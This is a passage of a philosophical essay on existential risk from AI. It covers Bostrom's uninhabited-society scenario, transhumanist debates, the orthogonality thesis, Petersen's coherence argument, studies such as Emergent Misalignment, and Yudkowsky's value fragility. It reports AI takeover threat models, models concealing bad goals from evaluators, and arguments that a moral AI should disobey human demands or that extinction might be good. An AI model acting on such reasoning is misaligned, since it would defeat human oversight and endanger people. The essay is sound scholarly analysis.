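5. A human kind of mind may no longer be an efficient way to group these abilities. The survivors could be single modules or vast networks of them, and perhaps none of them would be conscious.

Bostrom compares these networks to corporations to explain why step 5 would be a disaster. A corporation is complex and can achieve things that no individual could, but most people think it has no feelings of its own, and that closing it down is wrong only if doing so harms somebody. A world of only such structures, which Bostrom calls an uninhabited society, could be much richer and cleverer than ours yet contain nobody whose welfare mattered. In *Superintelligence* he calls the same kind of world "a Disneyland without children", because it would be full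 of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit.

This scenario is a loss because the machines are not conscious and cannot fare well or badly, not because they have replaced biological humans. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious but have no fun. Competition favours those who do nothing but dull, repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. They have no time for jokes, love, games, art or friendship, and eventually lose interest in them. People enjoy these things because our ancestors evolved a taste for them, and Bostrom sees no guarantee that such tastes will still be an advantage.

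People today have the time and money for a great deal of play because economies have grown faster than populations. Most of us don't try to have as many children as possible, and children take years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves immediately. Suppose their number doubled every week while the economy doubled every year. After ten weeks there would be about a thousand times as many uploads, but the economy would be only 14 per cent larger, so average income would have fallen by almost 99.9 per cent. Anyone who then spent time or money on something unproductive might be unable to pay for the computing they run on.

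Perhaps play would survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail is a burden, so it shows that its owner is fit, and human art and humour may work similarly. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt this. Much animal display is about attracting mates, which uploads may not need to do, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide better evidence of its abilities than a poem. Even if such displays continued, they might have no value in themselves. For example, rival chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest destroyed large amounts of their own wealth at ceremonies.

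Conscious, playful beings might survive as a shrinking minority. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because their competitors would use up most of the matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives.

Bostrom considers two remedies. One is to stop the ruthlessly efficient types from appearing, but some people alive today would probably copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them to spread, and he sees no ethical way to remove them. The other is to change the rules so that playful, conscious beings can compete, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds like ours. But any country that did this alone would be outcompeted by countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that, if competition is heading this way, only a "singleton" could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which might be a democratic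 world government, a dictatorship, or a benevolent superintelligence.

The remedy is also dangerous, because a singleton strong enough to control evolution permanently would be hard to remove if it turned out to be bad. The lasting dictatorships in Greaves's examples are singletons. Bostrom says he doesn't know whether competition would lead to an uninhabited society. Step 5 is the most doubtful, since consciousness may be part of what makes a mind good at learning and planning, in which case competition would preserve it. His claim that an uninhabited society would be a terrible loss is much harder to reject, because one would have to think that knowledge, wealth or complexity is worth having even if nobody is aware of it.

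### Is it un-transhumanist to be cautious?

The sociologist Steve Fuller, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls Bostrom's view of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". He complains that Bostrom treats risk as a threat instead of an opportunity. Fuller prefers a "proactionary" attitude of looking for what radical change might make possible. He thinks a catastrophe is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, and that the survivors could use the disruption to pursue ideals that would otherwise make no progress. His model is Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who found social opportunities in scenarios of nuclear war. Planning for an attack also helped to create the internet, because military planners wanted scientists to stay in contact during one.

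These examples don't support much of Fuller's conclusion. As he says himself, none of the worst Cold War scenarios came true, so people got the benefits of preparing for nuclear war without having one. Preparing for a disaster is a form of precaution. Bostrom can agree that societies sometimes learn from terrible events and still treat extinction differently, because nobody would be left to learn from it. If a misaligned AI might kill everyone, a transhumanist has an especially strong reason to be careful.

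Fuller also complains that Bostrom draws too sharp a line between people and machines, since humans might merge with their technology and a human mind might do better outside the body of *Homo sapiens*. Fuller says that Bostrom refuses to consider this, but the uploads in *The Future of Human Evolution* are human minds outside that body. Merging could make a takeover by a separate AI less likely, but it wouldn't make the takeover any better if it happened.

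Fuller thinks the success of a technological transition depends largely on whether people, perhaps in the next generation, come to see the changes as good. He recognises that those who didn't survive, or whose values formed earlier, may not agree. This standard is too easy to meet. If competition produced workers who were content with endless drudgery and didn't miss music or friendship, they would approve of their world, and Bostrom's joyless scenario would count as a success.

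Sorgner is wary of a different kind of precaution, using technology to improve our moral emotions. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that we need to do this because those emotions evolved for life in small groups and leave us unable to cope with dangers such as climate change. Sorgner fears that governments would have to force the technology on people, which he compares to totalitarianism. Nyholm shares that worry but notes that rejecting the remedy doesn't remove the danger. He suggests that being enthusiastic about new technology without asking whether human psychology can cope with it might itself be "the most dangerous idea in the world", a phrase the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had used for transhumanism.

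Nyholm thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and broke the rules for reporting it, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

Someone who shares Sorgner's values can accept Nyholm's point without accepting compulsory moral enhancement. Safety rules for AI companies limit what companies may do to everybody else but leave individuals free to change their own bodies and minds. An AI takeover would also end the freedom that Sorgner cares about. A singleton is harder to reconcile with Sorgner's values, because a world authority that limited copying or outsourcing would restrict what people do with their own minds. Bostrom accepts some such restrictions for the sake of the long-term future, but Sorgner might not.

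Nyholm contrasts Bostrom's early, passionate defences of transhumanism with his later worries about AI. When Nyholm presented this contrast at a symposium, David Wood of the London Futurists objected that both attitudes are present throughout. Nyholm agreed, though he still thinks the emphasis changed. The dates support Wood, since Bostrom published his first paper on existential risks in 2002, three years before *Transhumanist Values*. In a message that Wilson (2004) quotes, Bostrom also says that his essay on evolution had been half-written since 2001.

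### Would enhancement itself destroy what people value?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks transhumanists would lose much of what matters even if their plans worked. In *Humanity's End*, he objects to radical enhancement, which would take human abilities far beyond anything now possible, but not to moderate enhancement, such as genetic changes that made someone as athletic as today's champions. He fears that the most dramatic ways of improving our minds could kill us, that very long lives could lack some of our most valuable experiences, and that enhanced people could tyrannise everyone else.

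Agar's argument depends on what he calls species relativism, which *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) explains as the view that members of one species may properly value an experience or way of life that has no value for another species. Posthumans might therefore find no value in the human relationships, art and even morality that are precious to us. Bostrom expects posthumans to still enjoy things like quantum physics and chess, but according to Bronstein's 2010 review of Agar's book, Agar sees no evidence for this. Bronstein agrees, and notes that few people take much pleasure in picking lice out of each other's hair, as chimpanzees do.

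One of Agar's examples is people who no longer age. They could still die in accidents and would have many more years to lose, so he thinks they might become terrified of ordinary risks such as driving. They might also lose their attachment to the people and causes they love now. Worse, they might have good reasons to test new treatments on people who still age. Agar thinks defenders of radical enhancement have to show that such outcomes can be avoided.

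Blackford doubts that all human beings share a rich set of values. Even if they do, those values needn't include remaining human. People in many societies have resented ageing and death, and may have wanted longer and healthier lives for as long as they have valued friendship. Ageing also gradually stops people from doing things they value and enjoy. Someone who compares enhancement with staying 30 forever overlooks that they will age if they do nothing.

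Blackford thinks Agar's strongest point is about transformative change, which alters the standards by which people judge their lives. Someone might be glad to have become posthuman only because the process changed what they care about. Blackford replies that people face such choices all the time. Becoming a parent or a doctor changes a person's values, and most people are open to some changes of this kind. He admits that radical enhancement is riskier because nobody has been through it, so people can't meet posthumans and see what they are like, as a student can with doctors. He therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancements and pausing to assess the results before going further.

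This reply is sensible if enhancement takes centuries, but a superintelligence might offer every enhancement within a few years, leaving little time to see how the first people enhanced got on. Going slowly also doesn't guarantee a good result, because each generation could approve of the next small step, and the steps could still lead somewhere the first generation would have hated. But Blackford points out that our ancestors might have prevented many changes we now welcome, such as the end of many sexual taboos, if they had seen them coming. So a future that people today would dislike isn't necessarily bad.

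### Would it still be us?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), the political scientist Charles Rubin attacks writers who look forward to "post-biological" life. One of them is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would take over the world. He held that a person is a pattern, like a program, so a machine that preserves the pattern in your brain preserves you. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly wrote that "we will be software".

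Rubin argues that enthusiasts are promising benefits to people who won't be there to enjoy them. A machine version of you would think much faster, forget nothing, have different senses and lack the bodily needs that shaped your desires. He compares the machine and you to an adult and the baby in an old photograph, whom the adult can't remember being. Moravec himself conceded that immortals would have to "die bit by bit" as they replaced parts of themselves to keep up with competitors. The machines might also have a completely different idea of what is good, which would leave open whether their world was better than ours.

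The comparison with a baby supports transhumanists as well as Rubin. Growing up is normally good for a baby, even though the adult remembers nothing of being one and wants quite different things. Bostrom's 2008 essay suggests that a person could survive becoming posthuman if, for example, the changes were gradual and freely chosen, added abilities without removing old ones, and preserved the person's memories and many of their relationships. Rubin's objection is much stronger against a sudden upload that discards most of what the person cared about than against this kind of gradual change.

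Rubin (2009) later argued that transhumanists' belief in diversity is "perfectly consistent with human extinction", because if every way of being is equally welcome, a world with many kinds of posthuman and no humans is nothing to regret. He calls this nihilistic. The charge fits some writers better than others. In *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential*, for example, Ted Chu holds that human happiness matters only as it serves the evolution of the cosmos. Blackford answers that nobody has to adopt a cosmic purpose unconnected with anything they value.

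Other transhumanists also reject the idea that people should defer to evolution. In Hughes and Bostrom's 2007 letters to the *Hastings Center Report*, James Hughes agrees with Agar that transhumanists can't base their view on a drive to evolve, and describes transhumanism as an effort to escape the limits that evolution set. Bostrom observed in 2004 that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs' success wouldn't make the result good. Rubin likewise thinks nothing in evolutionary theory obliges humanity to commit suicide. Rubin and Bostrom therefore agree that an AI wouldn't deserve to inherit the world just because it had outcompeted us.

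### What separates transformation from destruction?

Most transhumanists would be pleased if *Homo sapiens* no longer existed in a thousand years because everyone had chosen to become something better. So they can't object to an AI takeover only because no human beings would be left. Their arguments suggest four possible differences between the chosen change and a takeover: people consented to the change, the posthumans are continuous with the people who came before, they are conscious, or they inherited human values. The table applies these tests to five cases.

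| Case | Consent | Continuity with existing people | Consciousness | Inherited values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People gradually enhance themselves by choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Uploads outsource their abilities until nobody is conscious | At each step | Lost along the way | No | Possibly |
| An AI uploads everyone by force, and their minds run well | No | Yes, if people survive uploading | Yes | Yes |
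| A conscious AI kills everyone and flourishes | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| An unconscious AI kills everyone to make paperclips | No | No | No | No |

Consent explains what is wrong with forced uploading, even if people are happy afterwards. It also fits Bostrom's emphasis on individual choice and Sorgner's on freedom. But in the outsourcing case, each upload agrees to every step because refusing would mean falling behind, and together they produce a world that none of them wanted. Enhancements that some people choose may also harm others, as Agar fears. A transhumanist who relies on consent has to decide whether a majority may transform the world when some people refuse.

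Porter suggests that transhumanists have an obvious motive for stressing their continuity with humanism and other respected traditions, because it reassures people who fear a break between humans and posthumans. But people can share a tradition with their successors without surviving as one of them. Personal continuity matters a great deal to people who hope to live for thousands of years, and killing someone ends it. Our grandchildren won't be continuations of us either, yet we don't think of them as having destroyed us. A good future can therefore contain new people, and perhaps new kinds of people, as long as nobody has to die to make room for them.

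Consciousness explains why the outsourced world would be empty, but it doesn't distinguish chosen enhancement from a takeover by a conscious AI. It also makes the verdict depend on an unsolved scientific question. Bostrom thinks a digital mind could be conscious, but his fellow transhumanist David Pearce has a speculative theory on which no digital mind of any significance can be. If Pearce is right, uploading is a form of suicide, and a civilisation of uploads would be as empty as one of paperclips. So the two could agree completely about what matters and still disagree about whether such a civilisation was a success or a catastrophe.

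A test of inherited values would rule out the paperclip maker, but an unconscious machine could pass it by pursuing goals it had learned from people, and the result might contain nobody who enjoyed anything. The test also can't require exactly the same values, because almost every generation of children would fail it. Lewis's theory offers a looser test, which counts a posthuman's values as ours if we would endorse them once we were fully acquainted with them. This brings back the problem of how we could know them that well without turning into someone else.

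A transhumanist can combine these tests. Consciousness and values bear on how good the later world would be, while consent and continuity bear on what happens to people alive at the time of the change. Someone who cares only about the later world has no strong objection to a conscious AI that kills everyone and then flourishes. Bostrom's core value does support a strong objection, because he wanted everybody to have the chance to explore posthuman life, and the AI would have taken that chance from eight billion people. How much weight this objection carries against trillions of happy successors depends on whether a transhumanist cares more that people become posthuman or that posthumans exist.

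## Would a superintelligent AI come to value what is good?

Some people doubt that a superintelligence would kill anyone. They expect a mind that reasons far better than ours to be better at ethics too, and so to see that wiping out humanity is wrong. If they are right, the risk argument fails however bad extinction would be. Defenders of the argument answer with the orthogonality thesis.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

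"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that almost every point on it is a possible mind. A machine could be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He thinks this sounds strange because we judge minds by the people we know. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

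"More or less" allows for exceptions. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong also excludes goals so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to check what they were.

"Intelligence" here again means skill at planning and prediction, which is Bostrom's narrow sense of the word. Some philosophers think a fully rational being would also recognise which ends are worth pursuing. Bostrom doesn't need to deny this, because a machine could lack that ability and still plan well enough to be extremely dangerous.

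The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, learning a moral truth wouldn't by itself change what a machine does. But Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. A machine might have stronger desires that override those beliefs, or it might become highly intelligent without ever forming them.

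Armstrong defends the thesis by working out what would follow if it were false. There would be some goal, G, that no superintelligence could have. A human society that badly wanted to build a superintelligence with goal G would fail even after a million years of trying. He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone connected an oracle to an AI of ordinary human intelligence with goal G, the AI could query the oracle about the consequences of each possible action and choose the one that best served G. Together, the two systems would be a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks this combination is impossible must also think that nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict consequences.

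### Possible minds and likely minds

Showing that a superintelligence could have terrible goals doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one that does. An engineer could build a car that turns left when the driver steers right, but the next car to leave the factory almost certainly won't do that. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. The risk argument needs a claim about likelihood, but a modest one is enough. If a superintelligence with bad goals would kill everyone, a 10 per cent chance of building one is alarming.

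Armstrong is less confident that the thesis holds for minds people could build than for minds that could exist. He also expects the first builders to aim at a narrow range of goals. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly concludes that if most possible goals would give an agent a reason to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before releasing a very capable agent, that it won't seek power.

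Bostrom also wrote in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This was plausible if engineers had to write the goal into a program. But companies now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models learn human moral concepts before anyone gives them a task. That weakens this reason to expect inhuman goals, but not the separate claim that such goals are possible.

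Critics also appeal to human experience. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects the "practical version" of the thesis because he thinks it would mean that education and knowledge don't make people morally better. According to Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Aaronson has also observed that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong lists exceptions, among them the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's germ-warfare experiments on prisoners. A few exceptions don't disprove a general tendency, but even a strong tendency among people would be weak evidence about machines, because nearly all people start with some sympathy for others, which knowledge can then direct.

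Peter Railton, a philosopher whom Dung discusses, notes that psychopaths have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. He therefore suspects that people learn about the world and about what matters morally in connected ways. If so, an AI with broad intelligence might acquire moral abilities by default. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* likewise argues that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. However, those values needn't include concern for others, and an AI doesn't have to evolve as organisms did.

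Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might lead to better behaviour. Treating people well might serve the AI's other goals, the AI might have a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They thought each was either insufficient or unlikely unless people designed the AI for it. An AI that cooperates only because people are useful has no reason to keep cooperating once it no longer needs them.

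### Would knowing what is good be enough?

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. It can support an argument that a superintelligence would be good:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Anyone who recognises that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motivation would be stronger than any conflicting goal.
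5. So a superintelligence would do what it ought to do.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The link between moral judgement and motivation is known as moral internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, which studies the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower. (These figures measure what philosophers believe, not how likely the views are to be true.)

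Followers of Immanuel Kant try to derive morality from rationality itself. Alan Gewirth, for example, argued that anyone who acts needs freedom and well-being, so they must claim these as rights, and consistency requires them to grant the same rights to every other agent. If that is correct, a superintelligence that killed people to make paperclips would be contradicting itself. But a machine could recognise that it needs electricity without thinking that anybody owes it electricity. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) repeats a related objection from Allan Gibbard, that the Roman emperor Caligula could be perfectly consistent while trying to maximise suffering.

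In *The Singularity*, Chalmers considers what would follow if Kant or Hume was right about whether rationality leads to morality. If Kant was right that full rationality brings morality, and intelligence brings rationality, then rapid growth in machine intelligence should also produce a "morality explosion". If Hume was right, it wouldn't, but people would have more control, because a machine could keep the values they gave it as it became more intelligent. People might then choose the wrong values, whereas if Kant was right their choice might make no difference in the end.

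*The domain of orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of his graph. Bostrom answers that a machine could be an excellent planner without fully understanding those truths. This protects the orthogonality thesis, but such a machine would lack an understanding that some humans presumably have, which fits poorly with the idea that it surpasses us in almost everything.

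Dung's reply applies even if the machine has no such gap in its knowledge. A professor might write excellent papers about why cruelty is wrong and give good moral advice, but feel no reluctance to be cruel. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making a sincere moral judgement when she calls cruelty wrong. Similarly, if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

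A realist could answer that the professor doesn't fully understand what she writes about. Perhaps nobody can grasp what is bad about agony without wanting it to stop. That is a claim about how minds work, not just about the meaning of "moral judgement", so it needs evidence. It might also apply only to minds that can feel, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't require feelings.

### Could an AI reason its way to ethics?

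Petersen gives an argument that doesn't require moral truths. Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible is unclear. Do staples count? Do clips 20 nanometres long count, although they could never hold paper? Does something count as a paperclip if there is no paper left, and nobody to use it? Nobody could answer all such questions in advance, and a goal like human happiness would raise many more. Petersen therefore argues as follows:

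1. A superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn what exactly that goal is.
2. It could do so only by making its goals and beliefs fit together coherently.
3. Coherence over time requires it to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
4. The same kind of connection links it to the people who designed it, and links them to everyone else.
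5. Working out one's own goals by making them cohere with everyone's is ethical reasoning, or something very close to it.

If this is right, a superintelligence with complex goals would probably be ethical. Petersen's machine would understand why people want paperclips and make useful ones without destroying the people who use them.

Petersen argues that coherence limits the goals an intelligent agent can have, and discusses a man imagined by Parfit who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the thought of pain on a future Tuesday. Bostrom accepts that this may be irrational but thinks the man could still be an excellent planner. Petersen disagrees, using Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who has the same indifference and books surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so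 she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Hortense plans badly because she has to work against what she will want later. But she has this problem because her goals change twice a week, and an unchanging desire for paperclips wouldn't cause it.

Petersen's step from the machine to its designers is also doubtful. An agent has a practical reason to cooperate with its successors, because they will carry out its plans, but no such reason to serve its predecessors. People know that evolution shaped them to reproduce, yet many use contraception without thinking they have misunderstood their own goals. Petersen can reply that a machine still unsure of its goal should treat its makers' intentions as evidence of that goal. This is plausible if engineers built the machine to learn its goal from people, but then it would be ethical because of its design rather than its intelligence.

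Petersen himself gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He finds each of his claims plausible, but five independent claims that are each 80 per cent likely have only about a one in three chance of all being true. He also allows an exception for simple goals. If someone could specify a paperclip completely, down to its alloy, shape and size, a superintelligence might pursue the goal of making paperclips without having to learn anything about what people want. In that case, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble."

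### Does the risk argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the risk argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

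In the premise about control, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a much higher level. People can reflect on their goals. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A superintelligence in this sense could reflect on its goals too. In the premise about goals, "intelligence" means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

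One could try to repair the argument by using only the instrumental meaning. But Müller and Cannon ask how a chess program, which has no information about anything outside the board, could threaten anyone. It would have to reason beyond the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They then ask why a program that could do this couldn't also question whether winning matters. Their example is a superintelligent player of the board game Go. According to the risk argument, it could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to improve its chances of winning, but it couldn't work out that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

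Häggström and Dung reply that the machine could have all of these thoughts, but its only standard for deciding whether to change its final goal would be that goal itself. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Since it judges by paperclips, it would normally keep its present goal. In unusual cases it would switch for the sake of the paperclips, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it for keeping its goal and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it switched. On this account the line isn't arbitrary, because being switched off affects how many games the Go player wins, while the value of other things does not.

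This reply works if the machine has one fixed final goal. Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence could keep such a goal, which is part of what is in dispute. People don't seem to have such a goal, and they often change what they care about. Dung suggests that an AI's final goal might be more like our drive to eat or breathe, which reflection doesn't remove. But people can sometimes override even a basic drive, as hunger strikers do.

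Müller and Cannon may therefore be right that some superintelligences would revise their goals. To show that we would be safe, they would also need to show that the revised goals would be good for us. As an AI reflects, its goals might change for a while and then settle. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle on almost any goals, and the Moral Realism Tall Order implies that all such AIs would settle on the same ones. Häggström describes a possibility between these extremes, suggested to him by Armstrong, in which an AI could settle on one of several sets of goals. Engineers would then have to start the AI with goals that lead to a good set.

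Müller and Cannon also consider whether relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, could rescue the risk argument. If relativism were true, the machine couldn't improve its goals by reflecting on them. They object that people who warn about AI would then have no way to argue with somebody who welcomed extinction. Häggström calls this objection a straw man. He is sceptical of moral realism, but says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

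They conclude only that no one has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, and they accept that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage.

### A good AI might not take our side

If there are moral truths, and a superintelligence would know them and act on them, then whether people would survive depends on what those truths are. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that only pleasure and suffering matter. In that case, the AI would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the AI would kill everyone.

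Bostrom suggested a compromise that would keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and use the rest of the accessible universe for hedonium. With about a hundred billion other galaxies available, this would sacrifice only about a hundred-billionth of the possible pleasure. As Häggström's discussion makes clear, people could impose this compromise only if they could choose the AI's values. An AI that acted strictly on hedonistic utilitarianism would turn the Milky Way into hedonium too.

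*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) adds the worry that trying to make AI friendly might leave us worse off than not trying. To look after people reliably, a superintelligence would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have feelings and goals, which only a rational agent could do. If Kant was right that rational agents come to share the same values, a machine designed to care for us might one day conclude that we don't matter.

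An AI could also care about people and still decide that humans shouldn't control the future. It might take power to prevent wars or to stop people from mistreating animals. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will have to disobey whenever our demands conflict with objective morality. Such disobedience might be welcome if the demands came from a tyrant, but it means that a company can't rely on moral insight to keep its systems under human control.

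Some philosophers would accept the AI's verdict. Dung says that if humanity's extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Others could reply that people have a right not to be killed, even for the sake of a better universe, so morality would not require killing them. In practice, if a superintelligence told us that morality required our extinction, we would probably have no way to tell whether it was right, mistaken or lying.

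### What present AI systems value

Dung thinks current training methods give some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, engineers reward a system for certain results, and it learns to get more of the reward. They can train a system to do well with almost any reward, even a pointless one like the points that kept the racing boat going in circles, so its skill is independent of its apparent goal. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world abilities no matter what it was rewarded for. This is even less clear for language models, which learn much of what they know by predicting human writing.

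In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, then checked whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. Larger models were more consistent, and their preferences were more alike. This is a kind of convergence, but not on anything obviously good. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. The similarity between models could come from similar training data rather than moral insight. Forcing a choice may also produce a preference where a model has no settled one, and a choice between two written descriptions doesn't show how a model would act.

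Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), changed a model's apparent values with a small amount of extra training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with hidden security flaws and didn't warn the user. When they asked it a selected set of general questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers, and neither did a version trained on similar code in which the user had asked for the flaws for a lesson on security.

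So little extra training is unlikely to have changed the model's intelligence much, which suggests that ability doesn't fix a model's values. The experiment also gives some support to Petersen's idea that values hang together, because training in one kind of bad behaviour affected answers about many other things. In this case, though, the model's answers became more uniformly bad. Good training might spread in the same way. (How much would be lost if an AI's values ended up only slightly wrong is a separate dispute.)

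*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The researchers used a language model to turn decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works of science fiction into more than 9,000 questions, and compared models' answers with human votes on a smaller set. The fictional machines made the choice people preferred only 21.2 per cent of the time. A language model did so 79.4 per cent of the time, or 95.8 per cent when given a written list of ethical rules. The researchers think these results challenge the orthogonality thesis and make the paperclip scenario unlikely.

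Their results are evidence about models trained on human writing, but they don't contradict a thesis about which minds are possible. One test even supports the thesis. A prompt designed to draw out bad answers lowered the model's agreement with people to 23.3 per cent without changing the model or its knowledge. Adding the ethical rules raised agreement to 92.3 per cent.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a language model whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence against the idea that advanced AI would interpret instructions as crudely as a fairy-tale genie. But a model that understands what people mean and can explain why something is wrong might still not be motivated to avoid it, as the rule-breaking AI agents of 2026 suggest.

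These studies show that current models can learn to give answers most people would approve of, and that further training or a different prompt can change those answers. A superintelligence might learn mainly by pursuing rewards instead of from human writing, or be able to alter its own goals. None of these experiments tested either possibility. A superintelligence's answers to moral questions would also be harder to trust, because a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them, and a more intelligent system would be better at predicting which answers people wanted to hear.

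## How far can an AI's values differ from ours before the future loses most of its worth?

An AI that learned its values from people might get most of them right and a few wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this could be almost as bad as getting them all wrong. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply this claim. Even if an AI could have any goals at all, one with goals close to ours might create a future almost as good as the one we would choose.

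Yudkowsky argues that human values are both complex and fragile. They are complex if no short description captures everything people care about, and fragile if leaving out or changing one component can ruin the whole. Neither property implies the other. A long novel is complex but survives a few misprints, while a phone number is simple but useless if one digit is wrong.

### What "complex" means

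The American philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. They include life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, fairness, freedom, peace, adventure, self-expression and a good reputation. The list would be shorter if some of these were only means to others. Perhaps we value freedom only because it makes people happy. A machine that could change things only slightly might not show whether this is true, since a little more freedom often makes people a little happier. But a much more powerful machine could make them happier still by keeping their brains in permanent bliss, with no freedom at all. Anyone who thinks this would be a loss must value something besides happiness.

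Each item on the list also involves further conditions. Suppose you ask a machine to create worthwhile happiness. It could fill the universe with tiny programs that register rewards. If you specify that you meant happiness for people, it could put a wire in the pleasure centre of everyone's brain. If you rule that out, it could give everyone a perfect virtual world. If you object that the friendships there would be imaginary, you would still have to specify what makes a friendship good. The machine couldn't have worked out any of these conditions from the earlier ones.

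Yudkowsky contrasts this with learning facts. A mind that can answer many kinds of factual question has probably learned general principles of evidence, which will help it answer new ones. He doubts that any similar principles would lead a mind from a few correct moral judgements to the rest.

Frankena's list describes what people value, but what is good might be simpler. A hedonist can accept the list as a description of human desires and still hold that only pleasure has final value.

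### Two minds with something missing

Yudkowsky supports the claim about fragility by imagining a mind that has almost every human value but lacks our dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. An intelligent mind need not get bored, because it needs only enough curiosity to find good options. Someone who has just moved to a town and cares only about good dinners, for example, should try several restaurants and then keep going back to the best. Yudkowsky expects most possible goal-maximising minds to behave like this, and he thinks the human wish for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of our evolution.

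In another case, the mind values everything people value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but no one is conscious to enjoy them. The result resembles Bostrom's uninhabited society, but it comes from a gap in one mind's values rather than from competition. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He also describes the reverse, a mind that seeks the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend but doesn't care whether it has done either.

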